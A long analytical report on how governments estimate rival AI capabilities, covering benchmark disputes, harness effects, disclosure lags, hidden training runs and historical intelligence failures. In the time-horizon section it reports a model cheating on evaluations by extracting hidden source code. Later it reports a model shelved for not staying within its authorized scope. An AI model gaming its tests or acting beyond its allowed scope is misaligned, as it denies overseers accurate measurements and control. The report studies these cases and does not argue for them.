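The research institute Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and lists estimates of the compute used to train each model. GPT-4, from March 2023, took about 21 trillion trillion operations to train and scores 125.8. DeepSeek's R1, from January 2025, took about 4 trillion trillion and scores 139.3. xAI's Grok 3, released the following month, scores 138.7, but Epoch thinks it took about 350 trillion trillion, almost ninety times as much as R1. Anyone who judged these two models by training compute would have expected Grok 3 to be far ahead.

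The best-known estimate of algorithmic progress comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024), which found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The same performance therefore needed about 2.8 times less compute each year, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed that the figure was about 4. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that some of the most important improvements save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones. If so, the rate differs between laboratories that train at different scales.

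This spread greatly affects an intelligence analyst's estimate of when a rival will catch up. Suppose a Chinese laboratory has a tenth of an American competitor's compute. To match the American laboratory's current model, it needs algorithms ten times as efficient, so the compute required must halve 3.3 times. That would take 17 months at the fast end of Ho and colleagues' range, 27 at their central estimate, and 47 at the slow end.

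Measured gaps are much shorter than any of these. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than the Chinese companies Minimax and Zhipu combined, yet the best Chinese models trail by only months. Chinese laboratories may have unusually good algorithms, and they may also be learning from American models through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Tom's Hardware reports that many people credit distillation for much of China's progress, though several leading Chinese laboratories deny it. Outsiders can't easily tell these explanations apart, but the difference matters because a laboratory that depends on distillation will have trouble overtaking the models it learns from.

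### Released models, test scores and spies

A rival's released models are the best public evidence of what it can do. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the numbers that make up the model and run it on their own machines. American officials can therefore test them directly, although these tests don't show what unreleased models can do.

The companies' own test scores are less reliable. According to DeepSeek's figures, its V4 Pro model was about as good as American models released two months earlier. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model in April 2026 and found that it performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old (CAISI, 2026). On GPQA-Diamond, a well-known set of science questions, DeepSeek's model scored 90 percent and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91. On a programming test that CAISI had built and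 kept private, DeepSeek's model scored 44 and Opus 4.6 scored 60. CAISI found a similar discrepancy with another Chinese model, GLM-5.2. Its developer placed it between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI judged its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025.

Such discrepancies don't have to involve fraud. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* says that companies across the industry normally tune models toward benchmarks, and that many buy training data for benchmarks where they are behind. Private tests avoid much of this problem but can underestimate a model. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and *How far behind are open models?* warns that hosting faults can make a model perform worse without anyone noticing. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 on its own cloud-based chips and reproduced one of the developer's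 scores to check that the model was working properly.

Espionage is one of the few ways to learn about a model before its release. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that American laboratories have lax security, while Chinese ones are probably much harder to infiltrate. If so, Beijing may know more about American progress than Washington knows about China's. A state that fears sabotage also has good reason to feed its rival false information that understates its own progress. A state may not believe that a spy who copies its laboratory's files is only monitoring it, since the same files would help the spy's country catch up.

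### One model, several scores

Even a tester with full access to a model can be unsure how capable it is. The nonprofit METR measures models by their time horizon. It gives a model more than 100 programming tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, estimates how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer, and finds the length at which it would succeed half the time. A model with a time horizon of two hours has a 50 percent chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours, though the model might finish much faster.

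In June 2026, METR (2026) reported three values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model had cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way, for instance by extracting hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The result depended on what METR did with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
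| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Each rule can be defended. A model that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the task, but it might have done it honestly if cheating had been impossible, and finding a hidden answer also takes skill. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the lowest value puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. METR considers none of the three values robust. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, but based this on the long-term trend and on other scores that OpenAI had shared. A foreign intelligence service might not have had those scores.

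Results also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and controls what the model can remember between steps. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals the player must work out. People can solve all of them. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with one harness and 99.9 percent with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

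The standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve their hidden reasoning between moves and compress long histories. With that harness, Astra scored 96.7 percent even with its reasoning setting turned off, compared with 35.2 percent in the standard harness. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare different companies' models, and the other to see what a model can do with the tools its developer made for it.

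A model's capability is easy to confuse with the effect of its harness, the software used to run it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with the 7.8 percent scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the standard harness. Part of the apparent leap came from the change of harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown how much two harness features could raise its models' scores. A government that tests a rival's model in its own harness may get much weaker results than the rival can.

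### How far China is behind

In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, and assessments of its capabilities differed. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the leading American models in a test of front-end coding, the programming of what users see on a website. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, thought that its benchmark scores overstated its ability and that it was probably six months behind. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the best American models at cyber tasks.

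Other estimates differ almost as much. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* gives figures from Britain's AI Security Institute, and Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* gives a Bloomberg Intelligence figure based on the LiveBench benchmark.

| Date in 2026 | Comparison | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|
| April | Top American and Chinese models, Stanford AI Index (Caixin Global) | 2.7 percent |
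| May | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier (CAISI) | About 8 months |
| May | Open-weight and closed models of any country (Epoch AI) | 4 months on average |
| July | Chinese open-weight and closed frontier models on cyber tasks (NDTV) | 4 to 7 months |
| July | Kimi K3 and the closed frontier (thezvi) | At least 4 months, probably 6 |
| October | Top American and Chinese models on LiveBench (Mint) | 3 percent |
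| November | Chinese open-weight models and the frontier (Tom's Hardware) | 3 to 6 months, perhaps growing to 9 |

The gap between American and Chinese models looks smallest in percentage scores. On LiveBench, DeepSeek's newest model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's scored 83.4. But a difference this small can represent many months of work if the test has become too easy to separate good models from very good ones. Tom's Hardware reports a wider gap on an index that combines a wide range of benchmarks, with 65 points for the leading American model and 47 for the leading Chinese one.

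Measuring the gap in months is also difficult because companies release models at irregular intervals. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* describes three solutions. The first two match a Chinese model to an American model with a similar score. Suppose a Chinese model released in September scores 150, and American models scored 148 in March and 152 in June. Matching it to the March model gives a gap of six months, which is too long, and matching it to the June model gives three, which is too short. The third solution fits a smooth trend to each country's scores and measures the distance between the trends.

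Estimates of how many months one group of models trails another can depend heavily on the method used. Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index. It also found that the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, and at that rate 8 points take about seven months.

A country could cut its lag from ten months to seven and still fall further behind in capability, because models now improve faster. Models without the newer reasoning methods had been improving by only 6 points a year. At that pace, a seven-month lag would have been 3.5 points, but it is now about 8.

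The Trump administration has told CAISI to assess the state of international competition, and The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda. CAISI's chart shows the gap widening, while an index by the independent firm Artificial Analysis shows it holding steady. CAISI did, however, commit to its benchmarks before seeing the results. Epoch, which has no obvious stake in the answer, found that the gap averaged 7 months between 2023 and 2025, with a range of 4 to 14. The 2026 evidence seems to best support a lag of 4 to 8 months for released models, though the lag could be longer for some skills, such as hacking, and close to zero for others, such as front-end coding.

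### The DeepSeek surprise

DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer, which had bought about 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips before the United States restricted their sale. In May 2024, DeepSeek released a model so cheap that it started a price war in China. In November it previewed a reasoning model, one that works through a problem at length before answering, and in late December it released DeepSeek-V3 with a detailed technical report. Specialists therefore had plenty of warning, but Gul (2026) recalls in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that hardly anyone else had heard of the company.

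On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on its V3 model. It was free to download and seemed to rival o1, OpenAI's best reasoning model at the time. American technology stocks lost about $1 trillion in value.

Much of the shock came from a figure of $5.6 million, which was the cost of the final training run for V3 but which many people took to be the cost of R1. DeepSeek had multiplied 2.788 million hours of chip use by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, and said in its report that the figure left out earlier research and experiments. It also left out salaries and the price of the chips, yet many people compared it with an American company's whole budget. Analysts at SemiAnalysis soon estimated that DeepSeek had spent well over $1 billion on servers. In September 2025, DeepSeek disclosed that turning V3 into R1 had cost another $294,000.

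R1 showed that a Chinese laboratory could use compute very efficiently and reproduce a new American method within months, but not that China had taken the lead. It scores 139.3 on Epoch's index, between OpenAI's o1-mini (136.6, September 2024) and o1 (142.7, December 2024). R1 also didn't show that compute no longer mattered, since a method that gets more out of a few chips can usually get even more out of many. Amodei argued within days that V3's cost was roughly in line with the existing trend, and that it matched American models 7 to 10 months older. His company competes with DeepSeek, and he was arguing for tighter export controls, but later measurements broadly support him.

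AI Frontiers quotes a report in *The Cipher Brief* that senior policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations, and many leading AI developers, said they were surprised by DeepSeek. *The Cipher Brief* inferred that the intelligence agencies had not looked into DeepSeek closely enough to give a warning.

By August 2026, some analysts thought the reaction had been overblown. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, and that only later Chinese models, such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, could do many of the tasks that American companies make money from. Qian thinks many Americans are still living in the "DeepSeek shock", in which they see that China trails on benchmarks but suspect it has some advantage that benchmarks don't capture.

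DeepSeek's later models suggest that the first reactions were partly right. In CAISI's 2025 evaluation, reported by NIST, DeepSeek's models lagged behind the best American ones, and V4 Pro was still about eight months behind in April 2026. Mint reports that V4.1 Flash, released that September, ranked sixth on LiveBench. DeepSeek has stayed within a year of the frontier for almost two years with far less compute than its American competitors, so Washington was right to stop believing that China couldn't compete. But it has not overtaken the American companies, as some people expected in January 2025.

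### The missile gap

American intelligence made the opposite mistake in the late 1950s. After the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) and launched Sputnik in 1957, many Americans believed it would soon have far more ICBMs than the United States. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960.

Declassified estimates show that in August 1958, US intelligence agencies judged that the Soviets could have 100 operational ICBMs in 1960 and 500 in 1961, or 1962 at the latest. By February 1960, the agencies expected 140 to 200 on launchers by mid-1961. In September 1961, they cut the estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. Historians now put the real number at the time at about four, and the United States had been ahead throughout.

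The early forecasts were mostly about what Soviet factories could produce if Moscow gave missiles priority, which it didn't. The first Soviet ICBM, the R-7, was huge, took many hours to prepare and needed an elaborate launch site, so the Soviets built only a few and waited for a better design. Nikita Khrushchev still boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. He was bluffing, but the boast fitted what the Americans already feared.

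American U-2 spy planes found no large missile force in the Soviet Union, but they had photographed only part of the country. Air Force officers, whose service stood to gain bombers and missiles from a larger threat, argued that the missiles were in the other part. The Army and the Navy gave much lower estimates. These flights ended after the Soviets shot down a U-2 in May 1960. Satellites started returning photographs that August, and within about a year they had covered enough of the country to settle the argument.

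An analyst who forecasts China's AI capabilities from its electricity supply or number of engineers is making much the same mistake as the forecasters of 1958. But the mistake may be harder to correct with AI. Missile launchers are large and stay in one place, so analysts with good enough cameras could eventually count them all, whereas they can't photograph an algorithm.

### False alarms and missed warnings

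AI Frontiers considers what these errors would mean under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which each side has to notice when the other is close to superintelligence. In its example of a false alarm, China stockpiles advanced chips for a nationwide cloud computing service, and American analysts wrongly conclude that it is surging ahead. Washington might then activate its plans for sabotage. In the example of a missed warning, American spies fail to notice that a Chinese laboratory has adopted a powerful new model architecture, and China reaches superintelligence before the United States can respond.

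States have both overestimated and underestimated their rivals before. Langan Riekhof and Lin describe the American estimate in 2002 that Iraq was continuing its programs for weapons of mass destruction. The conclusion seemed reasonable because Saddam Hussein had used such weapons before, had deceived inspectors and was obstructing them again, but American forces found no such programs after the invasion. Langan Riekhof and Lin also describe the 1968 Tet Offensive in Vietnam. American analysts detected the Communist buildup but didn't expect a major attack during the Tet holiday, so the offensive's scale and timing surprised them.

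AI Frontiers recommends that governments watch talent, energy, new algorithms, new architectures and more efficient ways of learning from data, as well as compute, chips and data centers. Watching more indicators should reduce missed warnings, but it could easily produce more false alarms. If an agency watches ten independent indicators, each with a 10 percent chance of going off when nothing unusual is happening, the chance that at least one goes off is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. The agency would need a rule for how many indicators have to agree, and a stricter rule would bring back some of the missed warnings.

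Two agencies can see the same good indicator and still disagree widely about whether a rival has made a breakthrough, because they started with different estimates of how likely one was. Suppose an indicator goes off in 80 percent of cases in which a Chinese laboratory has made a breakthrough, and in 10 percent of cases in which it hasn't. An agency that starts with a 5 percent estimate would expect 50 breakthroughs in 1,000 such cases, 40 of which set off the indicator, and 95 false alarms among the other 950. When the indicator goes off, that agency should therefore put the chance of a breakthrough at 40 out of 135, or about 30 percent.

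A second agency starts with an estimate of 20 percent, perhaps because it knows more about the laboratory's staff. It would expect 160 correct alarms and 80 false ones, so the chance of a breakthrough is 160 out of 240, or about 67 percent. Both agencies have read the same report and applied the same rule correctly, but the first now thinks a breakthrough is unlikely while the second thinks it is probable. If both governments would act at a threshold of 50 percent, only the second agency's government would act.

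More evidence would bring the agencies' estimates closer together. If a second indicator, equally good and independent of the first, also went off, their estimates would be 77 and 94 percent. But if both indicators depended on the same informant, the second might add nothing, and an agency that treated it as independent would become far too confident.

The hit rate and the false-alarm rate are also guesses, because nobody has seen enough AI breakthroughs of this kind to know how often an indicator would detect one or give a false alarm. If the true false-alarm rate were 30 percent instead of 10, the first agency's estimate after the first report should be 12 percent, not 30, and the second agency's should be 40 percent, not 67.

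## Undisclosed training runs as a source of surprise

A government that tests every model its rival releases can still be months out of date, because developers finish models well before they release them. The disclosure lag is the time between a developer obtaining a capability and a rival learning of it. During this lag, the developer can use the new model while the rival plans around an older one.

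### From planned run to public release

Leaving spies aside, this is roughly who knows about an American model at each stage:

| Stage | The company | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned run | Knows the budget, the chips and the schedule | Knows what the company tells it | Sees new data centers and large chip orders |
| Finished training | Sees the first test scores | Knows what the company tells it | Sees nothing new |
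| Internal use | Learns how well the model does real work | Can test the model if the company agrees | Hears rumors and reads published research |
| Limited access | Learns what chosen customers do with it | Can often get access | Knows the model exists and reads outsiders' test results |
| Public release | Watches the public use it | Can test it freely | Can test it, perhaps through a third country |

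Beijing can see less of a foreign AI project once training starts, just as the model begins to matter. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. That is long enough for a rival with satellites to see that more compute is coming. Once the chips are running, the rival may learn nothing more until the company announces a model.

Internal deployment means that a developer uses a model inside the company before or instead of releasing it. The company's programmers and researchers benefit from the model at this stage, and nobody outside the company needs to know about it.

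For a Chinese model, the last two columns swap, with some differences. Chinese rules require companies to file generative AI services with the internet regulator before offering them to the public, so Beijing will know of them by then. Washington can examine a released Chinese model more closely than Beijing can examine most American ones, since many Chinese models are open-weight.

Three American models from 2026 show how much outsiders can learn before a public release. In April, Anthropic was giving only selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking abilities had drawn a lot of attention. Lohn (2026), in testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, argued that China would have to steal Mythos to find out what it could do. That is a little too strong, because METR had tested an early version in March and published the result in May, so Beijing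 could read that the model's time horizon was at least 16 hours. But a government can't tell from a time horizon which of its own networks the model could break into.

On October 6, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, according to *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A foreign government could therefore confirm that the model was very good at mathematics, but could not tell when OpenAI had finished training it, how much compute each proof had taken, or how good the model was at anything else.

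OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On September 28, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved it. According to Reuters, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. Outsiders now knew that a newer model existed but couldn't test it. A suspicious official in Beijing could not have ruled out that the American military was using it.

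Theft can cut the disclosure lag to almost nothing. Lohn notes that leading AI companies also hold a backlog of thousands of newly found software vulnerabilities, which makes them more tempting targets. In *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, Shah and Feldman (2026) warn that American and Chinese companies increasingly lease space in the same data centers, where a spy could walk in and plant a device without sophisticated hacking. A thief could also benefit from stealing training methods instead of the model itself. RAND counts methods for training models more efficiently among an AI company's most valuable assets and warns that a leak could save a rival years of work.

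### Why developers keep quiet

Companies mostly stay silent about new models for commercial reasons. They want to finish testing, keep their methods from competitors and choose their launch date. Secrecy for security is meant to keep thieves and hostile governments from getting information they could use. Deception goes further and gives a rival a false picture, for example when a company says it has nothing better than its last release.

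A developer's silence about a training run can look the same from outside whether the motive is commercial, security or deception, because a rival state sees only that no new model has appeared. The rival has to guess the motive, and the guess affects what it expects next. Commercial silence usually ends within months, when the company wants to start earning money from the model. Silence for security reasons could last for years, and deception suggests that the developer is preparing something it expects others to resist.

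A company might even hide its progress from its own government. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* considers a company whose AI has begun to speed up its AI research dramatically. If the company announced this, its competitors might race harder, and the government might slow it down, shut it down or nationalize it. The argument is speculative, and secrecy might depend on the silence of hundreds of employees. But if Beijing discovered such a project, it would probably assume that Washington had known all along, because states tend, as Jervis describes, to see rivals as more centralized than they are.

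### What the law makes developers disclose

The European Union's AI Act can require notice before a model is finished. It presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training takes more than 10 trillion trillion operations, about half of what GPT-4 took. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that the model will pass it. Companies plan large runs in advance, so the notice can fall due during training. But the Act covers models put on the European market, and it exempts systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes. It may never apply to a model that an American company uses only for its own research in the United States.

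California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 100 trillion trillion operations, with the heaviest duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish their approach to catastrophic risks and, by the time they deploy each new frontier model, a report on it. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another agreed schedule. The public can't obtain these summaries under the state's open-records law.

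New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It resembles the California law but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, where California normally gives them 15 days.

President Biden's 2023 order on AI required companies to tell the Commerce Department about training runs above 100 trillion trillion operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and since then the US government has depended largely on what companies choose to share. The European Commission may therefore have a firmer legal right to early notice of an American model than the US government does.

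A foreign state learns little from these disclosures. The published reports come out with the model, which the state can often test for itself by then. The EU AI Act requires the European Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, which might occasionally reveal a model before its release. A spy would learn more from the confidential filings, but they mostly concern risks, which a company could describe without giving its test scores or schedule.

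### How much six months can hide

*When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) estimates that the time horizon of the best models doubles roughly every four months. If a company improves at that rate and hides its progress for six months, its best model will have a time horizon 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, times as long as its rival thinks, such as 28 hours instead of 10.

The result is sensitive to the doubling time. METR's January 2026 table gives 89 days for the period since 2024, which would make the factor 4.1. The older trend, from 2019 to 2025, had a doubling time of about seven months, which would make the factor 1.8. The calculation also assumes that the company's last release was the best model it had at the time, and that time horizons are still meaningful at this length. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

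A lag needn't surprise a rival that knows about it. If Chinese analysts know that American companies usually hold models back for three months, they can add three months of progress to whatever they see. A six-month lag would then mislead them by only the remaining three months, a factor of about 1.7. The greatest danger comes when a company that used to release its models quickly starts holding them back and its rivals don't notice.

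A time horizon 2.8 times as long also doesn't make a country 2.8 times as powerful. METR's tasks are mostly programming, and an army that wants to use a new model still has to connect it to its own systems, test it and train people to work with it, which could easily take longer than six months. But a hidden improvement could make far more than a 2.8-fold difference if it carries a model past some threshold. Suppose that breaking into a certain military network would take a skilled person 20 hours. A model with a 10-hour horizon would fail at such a task more often than not, so a defender who had prepared for that model would be surprised by one with a 28-hour horizon, which would succeed more often than not.

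### When a hidden model speeds up research

The surprise is larger if the company uses its hidden model to do AI research. Suppose the model lets its researchers work twice as fast. They then make a year of ordinary progress in six hidden months. That is three doublings, so the hidden model's time horizon is 8 times as long as expected instead of 2.8 times. Without the model, the rival can't speed up in the same way. If it extrapolates from past releases, its error will also grow every month, because those releases came from a period of slower progress.

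Some evidence suggests that AI is already speeding up AI research. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote over 80 percent of the code it merged in May 2026. In September it added that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February, though it used its own models to assess this. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

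But people still did much of the work. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks at OpenAI needed human intervention. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Writing code faster also doesn't help much if researchers spend most of their time waiting for chips to run their experiments.

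Epoch AI's index of capabilities rose at a steady rate between September 2024 and September 2026. If AI had doubled the overall pace of research early in 2026, the index would probably have risen faster after that. It therefore seems likely that AI has sped up engineering a good deal and progress as a whole much less. But the index covers only models that outsiders have been able to test, so it can't rule out a recent acceleration inside a company, which is the possibility that would worry a rival most.

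### Whether a state could hide a large run

No international agreement obliges states to declare their training runs, so for now a state can carry out an undeclared run in a data center that everybody knows about. The same cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis or a military program, according to an article in War on the Rocks. Secret sites would matter more if states agreed to inspect each other's known ones.

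A secret data center would leave several kinds of traces. The most visible is its cooling equipment. Epoch's researchers count the cooling units and fans in satellite images, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds suppliers' records, since data centers need many specialized parts besides chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests studying power grids, and also lists spies, whistleblowers and accidental leaks.

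Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts if nobody has tried to hide them. A site of that size holds roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips or the equivalent. Smaller sites look more like ordinary commercial buildings, which are far more common. They could not rule out that a state could actively hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think hiding one near the upper end would be difficult.

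The 10-megawatt figure is based on one open study, which used a program to classify satellite images. The program found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Four is a small number, and intelligence agencies may well have better methods than the public.

Sites in this range are large enough to train significant models. If an H100 sustains roughly 400 trillion operations a second, 10,000 of them could match the training compute of DeepSeek's R1 in under two weeks and of GPT-4 in about two months. A site with 100,000 could match Epoch's estimate for Grok 3 in about 100 days. However, none of these models was at the frontier by late 2026, and a hidden site would be competing with much larger disclosed ones.

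Counting chips gives an upper limit on the computing power available for undisclosed training runs. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. It is harder to find out where a chip is than who owns it, and Epoch had located the data centers that house only 15 percent of the chips. By December 2026, Epoch estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent.

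The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated how much compute China could divert if it began a year before an agreement to slow AI development. In its scenario *AI 2040*, a competent effort gets between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving Washington unambiguous evidence. The discussion under *Additional research for Plan A*, a post by the same group, puts the median at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for detection. This median exceeds Koopmanschap and Barten's limit because the scenario assumes a world with many more chips than today's. According to the post, members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and are still very unsure.

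Training runs will get harder to detect because reaching any given capability takes less power each year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, and reports that chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that better algorithms also cut the compute needed by a factor of 2.8 a year. Together, these gains cut the power needed by a factor of about 4.5 a year. A run that takes 130 megawatts today would take 29 next year and between 6 and 7 the year after, which is below the size that satellites reliably detect. Frontier models will be more capable by then, so this matters most if a model with today's capabilities would still be dangerous in two years.

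Dividing a run among several smaller sites also weakens satellite searches, because each site is less conspicuous, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* expects whistleblowers and records of who has handled each chip to remain useful even when the clusters are small. A small site employs fewer people who might talk, but a project with many sites could easily employ more people in total than one large site.

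Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) recounts that the International Atomic Energy Agency's safeguards, which concentrated on declared facilities, repeatedly missed undeclared ones. All the weapons programs behind those facilities ended or were discovered before they produced a weapon. That record is less reassuring for AI, because a training run takes weeks or months, while a nuclear program usually takes many years.

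### The chance that somebody finds out

Suppose a hidden project has a 20 percent chance of discovery each month. Its chance of staying hidden is then 80 percent for one month and 0.8⁶, or about 26 percent, for six. The chance of discovery within six months is therefore about 74 percent.

This assumes that the chance of discovery is the same every month, which may be wrong. Suppose instead that half of all hidden projects are poorly hidden, with a 40 percent chance of discovery each month, and the other half are hidden too well to ever be found. The average chance in the first month is still 20 percent. But over six months, 95 percent of the poorly hidden projects are discovered and none of the others are, so the overall chance is only 48 percent. Any project that is still secret after six months is almost certainly one of the well-hidden ones, and waiting longer won't help much. The chance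 of discovery could also rise with time, as more people join and leave the project.

A government that wrongly assumes its chances of detection are independent from month to month will be too reassured by finding nothing. If it initially sees a 10 percent chance that its rival has a hidden project, six months without a detection would lower that estimate to about 3 percent under the independent model, but only to between 5 and 6 percent under the mixed model.

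### Two Soviet secrets

The US government knew that the Soviet Union was working on an atomic bomb. In July 1948, a memorandum from the director of the CIA gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1953 as the most probable. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, about a year before the earliest date and four years before the most probable. Langan Riekhof and Lin cite this memorandum when they write that the test came at least five years before intelligence estimates had anticipated, but it doesn't quite support that claim.

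American analysts had underestimated how much uranium the Soviet Union could get, and they didn't know that the physicist Klaus Fuchs had given Moscow details of the American design. The test stayed secret for only a few weeks. The bomb exploded on August 29, 1949, and on September 3 an American aircraft on a routine flight east of the Soviet Union picked up radioactive dust. The news spread slowly within the American government, and a CIA estimate dated September 20 still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. President Truman announced the test on September 23.

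The biological weapons program stayed hidden much longer. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons in 1972 and soon afterward set up Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked in the program. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth, but some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible.

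Western governments learned the scale of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain. Boris Yeltsin admitted to the program in 1992. If Biopreparat had faced a 20 percent chance of exposure each month, it would almost certainly not have stayed hidden for two years, but it did so for more than fifteen. A large staff evidently doesn't guarantee a leak in a closed country.

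An atomic test scattered evidence across borders that nothing else could have produced. Biological weapons work needed no such test, and most of its equipment had legitimate uses. Like the bomb program, a large AI project needs huge industrial sites, but it can pass for ordinary business, as biological work could. It also has no equivalent of the atomic test, because a developer can find out what its model does without outsiders noticing.

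### Secret research in Intelligence Rising

In the role-playing game Intelligence Rising, teams play the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Tencent in a race to build advanced AI. They can act publicly or in secret. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

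Theft of models or algorithms was among the most common events. The success of secret research often depended on whether the team could keep hackers out. Late in the game, one bloc surprisingly often led in AI while the other led in hacking, and a single theft could then change who was ahead. Several teams often reached the most advanced level of AI on the same final turn, so a team that counted on a hidden lead could turn out not to have one.

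Players also deceived each other in most games. In one example, Microsoft signs a treaty not to advance AI until the necessary safety research is complete, then carries on in secret. States agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly in only a few games, and usually at least one important party cheated. American companies acted without their government's knowledge much more often than Chinese companies did. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked when it learned the leader was about to succeed.

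Gruetzemacher and colleagues also noticed that building up military forces could be less destabilizing than building up hacking capabilities. They suggest this may be because military forces grow in public view, while teams could develop hacking capabilities in secret.

The game's design could have produced some of these results. Its rules allow secret actions and let a team win through superior hacking or military power. The three facilitators helped design the game, decided during play whether many of the players' actions worked, and wrote the paper. They filled out a report form for only 17 of the 43 games. Many players worked in AI or AI governance or were training to. Most of the in-person games took place in Britain, so Western players usually had to imagine how Chinese leaders would behave. The games are therefore good for discovering how a hidden project might upset a race, but they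 can't show how often real governments or companies would start one.

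## Judging what a rival wants from AI

A government could know exactly how capable its rival's AI was and still misjudge what the rival wanted it for. Many American officials believe that China's government is racing the United States to AGI. Many China specialists think it mostly wants useful AI in factories, hospitals and government offices. If the specialists are right, China might give up little by agreeing to limits on the most advanced systems. Chinese officials also have to judge what the United States wants from AI.

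### Diffusion or AGI

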